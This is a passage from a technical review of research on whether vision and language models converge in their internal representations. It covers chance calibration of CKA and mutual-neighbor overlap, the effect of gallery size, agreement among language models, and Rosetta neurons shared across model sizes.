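Gröger and colleagues identify a second source of inflation in the choice of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 scores. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be above their average even if all of them are pure noise. If the scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum of M scores is at most

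μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

But the number of layers seems to matter very little in real models, because σ is small. Shi and colleagues shuffled the inputs for 136 pairs of vision and language models. On average, the maximum similarity over all layer pairs exceeded the highest average similarity for any single layer pair by 0.00006. Chance similarity in these models depends mostly on whether some layer has a large effective dimension.

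### How null calibration works

Null calibration estimates how similar two models would appear by chance by breaking the correspondence between their inputs.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge. Apply the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest again.
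3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 500.
4. Sort the 501 values, including T, and take the 476th as the threshold c. About 95% of the values are no higher than c.
5. Report the calibrated score, max(0, (T − c) / (1 − c)).

If the raw score T is 0.38 and the threshold c is 0.18, the calibrated score is (0.38 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.24. A raw score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays 1.

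Shuffling preserves the geometry of each representation, including its width and effective dimension, so the threshold adapts to the models being compared. Shuffling also works for any bounded similarity score without a new derivation. If two models are unrelated, their calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

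A positive calibrated score shows only that some relationship exists, not that the similarity came from learning. For example, untrained vision networks with the same architecture already share most of their nearest neighbors, and this overlap would still count as real similarity after calibration.

### Results for vision and language models

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, adding calibration. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs) and used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. Across all pairs, they correlated each measure's score with the language model's capability rank.

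| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA among near neighbors only | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one representation fits the other after the best rotation. Its scores come from a subset of 48 pairs. Unbiased CKA uses a different estimator, whose chance level is already zero.

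The correlation with capability fell by nearly half or more for measures that depend on overall geometry, but barely fell for neighbor-based measures. The same contrast appeared when video models replaced the image models. Calibrated CKA still shows a correlation of 0.45, which is a weaker trend, although Gröger and colleagues say it shows no systematic increase with model size. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is only about whether overall similarity grows as models improve.

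The mKNN trend survived calibration, which is unsurprising because the chance level of mKNN is about 0.01 for every pair. Calibration therefore subtracts nearly the same small amount from every score and can hardly change their order. The result confirms that chance inflation did not produce the trend, but other explanations remain possible.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbors are, using CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives weight only to inputs that are extremely close together. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero, and for most model pairs they did not differ significantly from chance. They therefore left distances out of the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

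The narrow-kernel test is weak evidence about distances because a narrow kernel treats almost all inputs as unrelated. This makes the raw scores very high and leaves little information for comparing the two models.

Gröger and colleagues point out that the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbors. Evidence of growing agreement on neighbors therefore supports both hypotheses. The case for preferring the narrower Aristotelian hypothesis depends on the fact that the trend disappears in CKA and similar measures after correction for chance.

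### Local against global, or relations against distances?

Unlike CKA, mKNN is local and does not depend on the size of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues attributed a result to mKNN's locality that may be due to its not depending on the size of distances.

To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs it has n − 1 links and no loops. The overlap between two models is the share of links that appear in both trees:

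tree overlap = (number of shared links) / (n − 1).

In the worked example with a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck, both models' trees link dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to truck, so the overlap is 1.

You and colleagues then made both mKNN and tree overlap sensitive to distance. They first put the two models on a common scale by dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile. A shared link no longer counts as 1 but as

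w = (smaller distance / larger distance)^(1/τ),

where a smaller τ demands closer agreement. If the two models' distances differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The three links in the example have lengths of 1, 5 and 4 in model A and 4, 5 and 1 in model B. At τ = 1 they count as 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which lowers the tree overlap from 1 to 0.5.

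Calibrated tree overlap rose with model size much as mKNN did, again across 204 vision-language pairs of the same kinds as before. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring agreement on distances reduced both at a similar rate.

| Strictness | mKNN retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is automatic, since a stricter standard can only lower the scores. But for both measures, the growth with model size also flattened as τ fell, which is more informative. The local and global results differed only under the strictest standards. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still significantly similar by mKNN and 40.2% by tree overlap. You and colleagues conclude that relations converge at both scales and that distances converge much less.

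Their figures also suggest that models agree approximately on distances. At τ = 1, the weight of a link is the ratio of the two distances, so retaining about 85% of the score implies that the models' relative distances for shared neighbors typically differ by roughly 15%. Part of that agreement may arise because the distances between near neighbors don't vary much in either model.

### How global is a spanning tree?

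A spanning tree connects the whole set of inputs, but most of its links can still be short. You et al. acknowledge this, and Shi et al. show how much it matters. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. If the tree connected an input only through longer links, replacing one of them with the link to its nearest neighbor would make the tree shorter. In the worked example, dog–wolf and car–truck are nearest-neighbor links. Only wolf–car, which connects the two groups, adds information about the larger arrangement.

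Nearest-neighbor links must make up at least half of any such tree, and they made up about 85% in the language models that Shi and colleagues tested. Among the links that a vision model and a language model shared, the median share of nearest-neighbor links was 87.5% for layers at mid depth and 88.9% for the last layers. A random selection of the tree's links would give only slightly less, 85%, so these high shares mostly reflect how spanning trees are built. Because most of the shared links are nearest-neighbor links, tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN at k = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968.

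The bridges are a better test of global agreement. Vision and language models shared a median of 1.6% of them at mid depth and 3.5% at the last layer, compared with about 0.1% by chance, so some agreement extends beyond nearest neighbors. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size. Across five sizes of the BLOOMZ language model, the rank correlation between size and bridge overlap was −0.16 at mid depth and 0.57 at the last layer, and the last-layer correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.23). Model pairs shared an average of only about 5 bridges at mid depth and 11 at the last layer, so the test could easily have missed a real trend.

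### Calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also question the loss of the CKA trend. When calibration is applied to the best of many layer pairs, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score.

Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 against a vision model, and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.12. A larger model's best layer scores 0.34, but its highest chance level, which comes from a different layer, is 0.20. With these chance levels as the thresholds, the calibrated score falls from 0.20 (0.18/0.88) to 0.18 (0.14/0.80), even if the best layer's own chance level is the same in both models.

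Shi and colleagues measured trends within four families of language models to see how often this happens. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models. The "best layers" columns use the highest score over all layer pairs.

| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Best layers, unbiased CKA | Mid depth, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
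|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5 sizes) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3 sizes) | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 sizes) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (7 sizes) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the maximum CKA across layers removed its upward trend with model size in BLOOMZ, reversed the trend in LLaMA-1 and weakened it in OpenLLaMA. At a fixed depth, however, calibrated CKA still rose with size in every family. Calibration hardly changed the mKNN trends.

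BLOOMZ fits the explanation well. From the smallest model to the largest, the best score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the threshold rose by almost the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184. The threshold usually came from the first two layers of the language model, while the best scores mostly came from layers near the end. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the threshold for the layer pair with the best score, the trend was 0.76.

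In LLaMA-1, the highest chance levels and the best scores both occurred in late layers. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the best score rose by 0.014 and the threshold by 0.033. Using the threshold for the best-scoring layer pair still gave a trend of −0.91. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the upward trend, but it gave −0.88. A mismatch between layers therefore can't explain the reversal in LLaMA-1. In its late layers, chance similarity grew faster than measured similarity.

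Calibration doesn't always remove a trend. For the Pythia models, Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would drop by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03. Raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by 0.006.

### Which conclusions stand

The chance level of raw CKA depends on effective dimension, so raw scores for models of different sizes are not comparable. Some of the growth in scores that researchers have reported came from a higher chance level.

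The claim that overall geometry does not converge is much less secure. Shi and colleagues repeated the pooled analysis on 187 pairs from a similar set of models, without the largest LLaMA. After correction, the correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas Gröger and colleagues found a fall from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mKNN stayed at 0.51. CKA's correlation fell by 0.10 more than mKNN's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.02 to 0.24, so the result doesn't establish that correction affected CKA more.

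The results for unbiased CKA are harder to reconcile. With 1,024 inputs, its typical chance value is only about 0.0014, so calibration should change almost nothing. In Shi and colleagues' data, calibration changed the correlation between unbiased CKA and capability from 0.37 to 0.36, as expected, but in Gröger and colleagues' data the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Nobody has explained this drop, so it is currently poor evidence against global convergence.

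Unbiased CKA is also the simplest way to avoid the dispute over thresholds, because its chance level is zero in every layer. By this measure, similarity in the best layers rose with model size in BLOOMZ and Pythia, rose weakly in OpenLLaMA and fell in LLaMA-1. Neither of the last two trends can be statistically significant, because each covers only three model sizes. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, and the results differ between families and layers.

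The distinction You et al. draw between relations and distances is better supported than their claim about global structure. Requiring stricter agreement on distances does flatten the growth in agreement with model size, but their evidence for global relations comes mostly from nearest-neighbor links. Shi et al. could not relate vision and language distances by an increasing curve, which means that the models also disagree about which pairs of inputs are closer, not only by how much.

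Growing agreement on neighbors is the best-supported form of convergence in this exchange, but it too depends on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues clip unusually large activations before comparing models, and the later studies do the same. When Shi and colleagues scaled each representation to length 1 without clipping, the trend in neighbor overlap (mKNN) across the BLOOMZ models at mid depth went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. The overlap is also small, since average mKNN at that depth with clipping exceeded chance by only 0.034 to 0.041, on a small gallery of 1,024 inputs.

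## Do models agree on fine distinctions or only on broad categories?

The evidence that models increasingly share neighbors comes mostly from sets of about a thousand captioned pictures. A set that small may contain only a few cars, so a car can have the same neighbor in two models simply because both place cars near each other. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures, most of the overlap between image and text models disappeared.

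### Adding inputs to the gallery

They illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car and its caption. In a sparse gallery, the vision model and the language model may have the same nearest neighbor because nothing else is closer. A dense gallery contains better matches for both. The vision model's nearest neighbor is now a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items, so the overlap is zero.

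mKNN therefore becomes a finer test as the gallery grows if k stays fixed. Ten neighbors are the closest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 inputs, but less than a millionth of a gallery of 15 million.

The main experiment compared DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model from Meta, with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA language model. At k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

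Pairs of models that process the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 as the gallery grew. These baselines are generous because the two OpenLLaMA models differ mainly in size and Meta trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate the largest. But DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which don't share a training recipe, also kept much more of their overlap than the image-text pairs did.

Koepke and colleagues checked several other explanations for the fall in overlap. Overlap still fell as the gallery grew when they chose the best layers again at every gallery size, and when they used other vision and language models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions, averaging 478 words, raised the overlap, but it still fell. Overlap also fell when they compared text with video and text with audio, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

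When k, the number of neighbors compared, was kept at 1% of the gallery's size, the overlap stayed stable as the gallery grew. In a gallery of 15 million, that means comparing sets of 150,000 neighbors, which tests broad similarity. With a million items, more capable language models had more overlap with DINOv2 at k = 10,000, but not at k = 10.

This affects the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis as well as the Platonic one. Gröger and colleagues described the agreement that survived null calibration as local, but their neighborhoods also covered about 1% or more of a small gallery. Koepke and colleagues argue that the models are agreeing on broad categories.

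An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the overlap expected by chance among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every scale, so above-chance overlap is not enough to show convergence. In the examples they show, most of the matches that remain in the largest galleries are near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

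### What the fall in overlap measures

Shi and colleagues respond that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale. As the gallery grows, an input's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it, so mKNN compares the models over shorter distances. Their "crossing law" describes how many of those neighbors should then differ between two models.

For an input and any cutoff distance from it in model B, let X be the number of its k nearest neighbors in model A that lie beyond the cutoff, and Y the number of other inputs that lie within it. If X and Y are equal, exactly k inputs lie within the cutoff, so these are the input's k nearest neighbors in B, and X of its neighbors in A are not among them. If X and Y differ, the number of A's neighbors missing from B's k nearest is between X and Y, inclusive.

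The law uses the cutoff at which the expected values of X and Y are equal. If κ is that common value, then

|expected number of missing neighbors − κ| ≤ √(κ/2).

With k = 10 and κ = 2, for example, the expected number of missing neighbors is between one and three, so the expected overlap is between 0.7 and 0.9. The law assumes that, given A's distances from the input, B's distances to the other inputs are independent of one another, which is true for fixed models and independently drawn inputs.

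Suppose model A spaces its inputs evenly along a line, and model B shifts each of them at random by up to one unit. With one input per unit, an input's ten nearest neighbors in model A extend five units in each direction, and most of them are still among its ten nearest in model B. With a thousand inputs per unit, the ten nearest lie within 0.005 units, and the shifts replace nearly all of them with other inputs. In both cases, the models agree about distances much longer than one unit and disagree about much shorter ones, but the ten nearest neighbors depend on the short distances only when the inputs are dense.

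Koepke and colleagues describe mKNN with a fixed k as a finer test in a larger gallery. When they expanded an ImageNet gallery from 1 to 49 images per class, mKNN at fixed k fell, but CKA and RSA remained stable. The fall therefore means that the two models' agreement does not extend to short distances, not that the models become less alike when researchers add inputs.

A finer scale doesn't always reduce overlap. Shi and colleagues conjecture that there are three cases when k is fixed and the gallery keeps growing:

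- Overlap approaches 1 if the representations are smooth and differ locally only by a change of scale.
- It settles between 0 and 1 if both are smooth but stretch some directions differently.
- It approaches 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together.

In an experiment with growing galleries, each doubling of the gallery reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and between pairs of vision models by about 14%. The vision-language result is consistent with substantial disagreement about fine distinctions.

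The conjecture remains unproved, and the crossing law's predictions for real models are untested. Shi and colleagues had planned to test them, but every method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities failed a preliminary check on synthetic data.

Overlap can also fall because the gallery contains many images for each caption, or many captions for each image. Koepke and colleagues showed this using a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added images, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. An image's nearest neighbors were increasingly other images of the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbors were other prompts, which lowered the overlap score. Web galleries contain many similar photographs with unrelated captions, so the same effect may explain part of the fall there.

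### Categories and details in images and captions

Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, whose images have class labels, to separate broad categories from details without relying on gallery size. Google's Gemini captioned the images, and the researchers compared DINOv2's representations of the images with 12 language models' representations of the captions. As a ceiling, they used the agreement between two vision models shown the same images, which on RSA was about 0.95 for models from the same family and 0.82 for models from different families.

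| Measure | Image-text agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |

The last row compares an image-text score of 0.79 with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

Over all images, CKA is much closer to its ceiling than RSA is, because CKA gives most of its weight to a few directions of large variance. Koepke and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the directions of largest variance in each model and then adding the others back one at a time.

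For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, RSA peaked at 0.75 with the top three directions, then fell to 0.55 when all directions were included. CKA fell by only 0.01. The top three directions carried about 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA. For almost all the other language models, RSA also peaked at three directions.

In the same comparison between two vision models or two language models, adding the remaining directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02, so these directions are not just noise. Models that process the same kind of data arrange this finer structure similarly, while image and text models arrange it differently.

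Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree about categories but organize the details within each category differently. The table supports only part of this, because agreement within classes is about as close to its ceiling as agreement between class averages is, and much closer than agreement over all images.

Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of images belong to the same class, so the low score over all images must come mainly from distances between individual images in different classes, not from the ordering within classes. For example, both models may place dogs far from ships on average but disagree about whether a photograph of a dog on a boat is closer to the ships. That is a disagreement about details, but not about which dogs resemble each other. The percentages don't show how high each ceiling is. If vision models agree less within classes than over all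 images, 80% of the within-class ceiling could still be a low score.

High neighbor overlap (mKNN) between vision models can also come largely from recognizing the same classes. With one image per class in the gallery, pairs of models had an mKNN of 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty images per class, mKNN rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because most of an image's ten nearest neighbors now came from its own class. If each model's ten neighbors were picked at random from that class, the two sets would still overlap by about half.

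### Do longer captions help?

A short caption omits most of what is in a photograph, so image and text models might disagree simply because they receive different information. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe each image at several lengths, from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement between image and text models rose with description length up to 100 to 250 words, then leveled off well below the maximum possible agreement.

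The Wikipedia pictures gave a similar result. RSA between image and text models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 with longer descriptions, while agreement among language models stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Koepke and colleagues conclude that missing information explains part of the gap and the rest comes from how the models organize information. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal species lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt.

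The plateau is stronger evidence about Gemini's captions than about how the models organize their representations. Gemini's longer captions may repeat themselves or leave out the details that most affect a vision model's representations. The researchers also averaged each language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption, which could obscure details that the model did represent. A different kind of description, or a different way of extracting the language model's representations, might narrow the gap further.

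### Agreement among language models

In the ImageNet experiment, six language models from different families had an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 within classes, so they order captions of the same kind of object in almost the same way. But Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found far less agreement about similar inputs.

They compared 16 models on 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. RSA over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. To measure agreement at shorter distances, they ranked all the distances in each model and then correlated the ranks for nearby pairs only:

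NW-RSA = Σ w(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ w(u − ū)² · Σ w(v − v̄)²].

Here u and v are the ranks of a pair's distance in the two models, and ū and v̄ are their weighted averages. The weight w is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbors in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. The correlation was only about 0.10 with k = 50, or 0.5% of the sentences, and rose to 0.31 with k = 2,000. When w = 1 for every pair, the correlation equals ordinary RSA.

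Part of this difference comes from looking at a narrow range of distances. A correlation usually falls when the values vary less, just as height predicts weight less well among people of nearly the same height. Suppose the ranks in two models are linearly related, with equal noise at every distance and a correlation of 0.53. Keeping only pairs whose ranks in one model vary a fifth as much would lower the correlation to about 0.12.

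The way Wu and Khosla select pairs lowers the score further. If two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be very close in the first model and at any distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. In an idealized case, this gives a correlation of about −0.6, not 0, so a score of 0.10 is well above what unrelated models would get. A second version of the measure avoids this problem by weighting each pair smoothly less as its distance in both models increases. Agreement at short distances was still much lower with this version, so the selection rule doesn't explain the whole result.

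### Why the two studies disagree

The narrow range of distances can explain at most part of the gap between 0.10 and the ImageNet scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Wu and Khosla found an RSA of only 0.53 when they included every pair, so about half of the gap existed before they narrowed the comparison.

The texts probably matter a great deal. Gemini wrote the ImageNet captions in a consistent style and described only what was visible, whereas web sentences vary in subject, style and quality. Koepke and colleagues found that RSA between two language models from different families was 0.75 with the original Wikipedia captions, compared with at least 0.92 for language models reading Gemini's descriptions of the same pictures.

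The ImageNet study searched for the best-matching layers of each pair of models, which also favors higher scores. Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer of every model in their main analysis. This probably lowered the scores, because RSA generally declined with depth in their other experiments. They did not report how the scores for nearby pairs changed with depth.

Their models were more varied too. Eight were encoders such as BERT, which learn from text on both sides of a word, and eight were models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which predict text from left to right. More than half of the possible pairs combined the two types. The paper reports only averages over all pairs, so we can't tell how much mixing types lowered agreement.

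Restricting the comparison to similar meanings had a different effect from restricting it to short distances. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that shared one property, such as meaning or grammatical form, and measured RSA within each group.

| What the sentences share | RSA |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.48 |
| Task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | 0.46 |
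| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Models agreed about as well on differences among 50 paraphrases as on differences among unrelated sentences. This fits the high agreement within ImageNet classes, because captions in one class also share a subject but are not necessarily each other's nearest neighbors. The narrow range of distances and the selection of pairs could therefore plausibly explain much of the drop from 0.53 to 0.10. The texts, layers and models more likely explain why the scores started at 0.53. Applying both measures to the same captions, layers and models would show how much each factor contributes.

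### Which distinctions language models share

Agreement at short distances doesn't show which properties of a sentence the models represent alike. To find out, Wu and Khosla altered the sentences given to one model but not the other. They then correlated the first model's distances between original sentences with the second model's distances from original sentences to altered ones. The correlation should fall if the models' agreement depends on what was altered.

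Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president," made almost no difference. Reversing the order of two sentences or rearranging an embedded clause also had little effect. Changing the logic of a sentence, such as by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel," lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

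Wu and Khosla interpret this as evidence that the shared geometry reflects logical meaning. However, the logical changes also replaced words, while the swap of president and doctor kept every word. They point out that the effect grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the different words don't fully explain it. The small effect of swapping roles means that who advised whom contributes little to the overall pattern of distances on which the models agree, though the models may still represent this distinction.

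The similarity between the models' representations depends partly on word order, not only on which words each sentence contains. Paraphrasing the sentences given to one model lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22.

Some of the two models' agreement has little to do with meaning. Their RSA was 0.38 when both received the same lists of real words, and still 0.31 for lists of invented words. Similar spelling or length could produce the agreement on invented words, so a moderately high RSA between language models doesn't establish that they share fine distinctions of meaning.

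## Do models grow less alike in some respects as they get larger?

According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, similarity between networks grows with their size and performance. Several results seem to contradict this, but they support different claims: that larger models are less alike than smaller ones, that they share a smaller fraction of what they contain, or that their similarity stops growing beyond some size.

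Suppose two small models have 1,000 features each and share 500. If two larger models have 10,000 each and share only 400, they are less alike in both the number and the fraction of features they share. If they share 2,000, they have more features in common than the small models did, but the shared fraction has fallen from a half to a fifth. If two still larger models also share 2,000, the number of shared features has stopped growing but has not fallen.

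### Networks that are large for their training data

Early evidence that size makes networks more alike came from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the same width within each group but different random starts. They compared the networks with a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate best:

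distance = 1 − Σ α_i ρ_i.

Here ρ_i is the correlation for pair i, and the weight α_i reflects how much of the first network's activity lies along its direction. The wider networks were much closer to one another. They were also more accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.96. Width varied across the groups, so it could have caused both the higher accuracy and the smaller distances. The synthetic experiments of Nielsen and colleagues show the same trend.

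Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a case where larger networks became less alike. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and compared their layers using CKA. In the largest networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation, a pattern they called a block structure. Every training run of a large network produced such a block, but the blocks from different runs were very dissimilar. Layers outside the blocks remained fairly similar across runs, as did the layers of smaller networks without a block.

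The larger networks were not worse classifiers. Making a 38-layer ResNet ten times as wide gave it a block but also raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 95.7%. The blocks depended on network size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed them when Nguyen and colleagues trained them on fewer images. Bangachev and colleagues report a compatible result, that two models align better when both have trained on more data.

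Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, and CKA depends heavily on high-variance directions. Suppose that in each of two runs, one direction accounts for 90% of the variance and ten others account for 1% each. If the ten small directions are identical in both runs but the large ones are unrelated, CKA is 0.001/0.811, or about 0.001. The weighting that Morcos and colleagues used would give a similarity of about 0.5, provided that every neuron carries a similar mix of the directions. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they used different measures.

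Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the large direction to a small group of images that activate the block very strongly. These images had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. A plain blue image strongly activated the first network but not the second, and a plain white image did the reverse. When the researchers left out the 10% of test images with the strongest effect, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined.

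This divergence seems to matter little for the task. Classifiers trained on successive layers of a block hardly improved from one layer to the next, and removing some of those layers lowered accuracy only slightly. Penalizing any direction that held more than 20% of a layer's variance eliminated the block without lowering accuracy, and made different runs more alike. Nguyen and colleagues worked mainly with small datasets and left open whether large language models behave the same way.

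The evidence from language models is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the probabilities larger models assign to text reconverge faster across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied when attention to the previous token develops during training in Pythia models. Among models of different sizes, the larger ones followed more similar courses. But runs of the same larger model varied more than runs of the smallest model (14 million parameters), which clustered tightly. These findings concern the timing of only one behavior.

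### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

The clearest evidence that larger models share a smaller fraction of their neurons comes from Rosetta neurons, which are pairs of neurons in two models that are each other's best match. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted them in models of roughly equal size. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other over about 10 million tokens. They also paired image generators with models that analyze images, such as DINOv2, with up to 5 billion parameters.

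In both kinds of model, the number of Rosetta neurons R grew as a power of x, the average number of neurons in the models compared:

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

The largest language models had about 2 million neurons, fifty times as many as the smallest. With α = 0.6, fifty times as many neurons means about 10.5 (50^0.6) times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. With α = 0.5 it falls to a seventh, and with α = 0.7 to just under a third. The power laws fit the counts closely, although several of the curves cover only three model sizes.

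The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so chance could produce many matches. If the correlations between two models with N neurons each were independent random numbers, about N/2 neurons in each model would have a mutual best match. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained networks, and the number didn't grow systematically with size. When they shuffled the inputs of one trained model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. This is far below N/2, probably because a few neurons are the best match for many others. The growth in Rosetta neurons therefore depends on what the networks have learned.

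The exponent also stayed in a narrow range below 1 when Dravid and colleagues loosened the rule to accept neurons among each other's top few matches. But counts for DINOv3, a newer vision model, did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3 is trained with an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are distributed among its neurons.

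Under a stricter standard, even the number of shared neurons can fall as models get larger. Using such a standard, Gurnee and colleagues classified about 1,530 of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small as "universal", but only 1,253 of the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the definition of a match.

### Features competing for neurons

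Dravid and colleagues attribute the power law to competition among features for neurons. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so only some features can have a neuron that represents little else. If two networks each have such a neuron for the same feature, the two neurons match. The remaining features share neurons, and each network mixes them differently, so those neurons rarely match.

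Their mathematical model ranks features by importance and gives the feature of rank r an importance of r^−β, with β greater than 1. The feature's isolation, s_r, is the strength of its signal in its best neuron relative to everything else in that neuron. A network with N neurons has a limited budget of isolation, and the model assumes that training finds the best way to spend it:

maximize Σ r^−β · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

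where κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than further purifying a clean one.

At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. The value of a little more is r^−β / (1 + s_r), and setting this equal for all such features gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond.

The budget determines r₀, which grows as N^(1/β) in large networks. The number of features isolated well enough to produce a match grows at the same rate.

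Suppose β is 2, r₀ is 100, and a match requires an isolation of at least 3. The first 50 features then have matching neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons raises r₀ to about 200, so the first 100 features have matches. Because the number of matches only doubles, their share of all neurons halves. The tenth feature also becomes much purer, as its isolation rises from 99 to 399.

The model produces the observed exponents if β is between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β separately, so this agreement only weakly supports the model. They did test another prediction, that Rosetta neurons become purer in larger models while the rest become more mixed. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among Rosetta neurons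 and fell among the others. In language models, Rosetta neurons favored a small set of output tokens more strongly as model size increased, while the others showed little such preference at any size.

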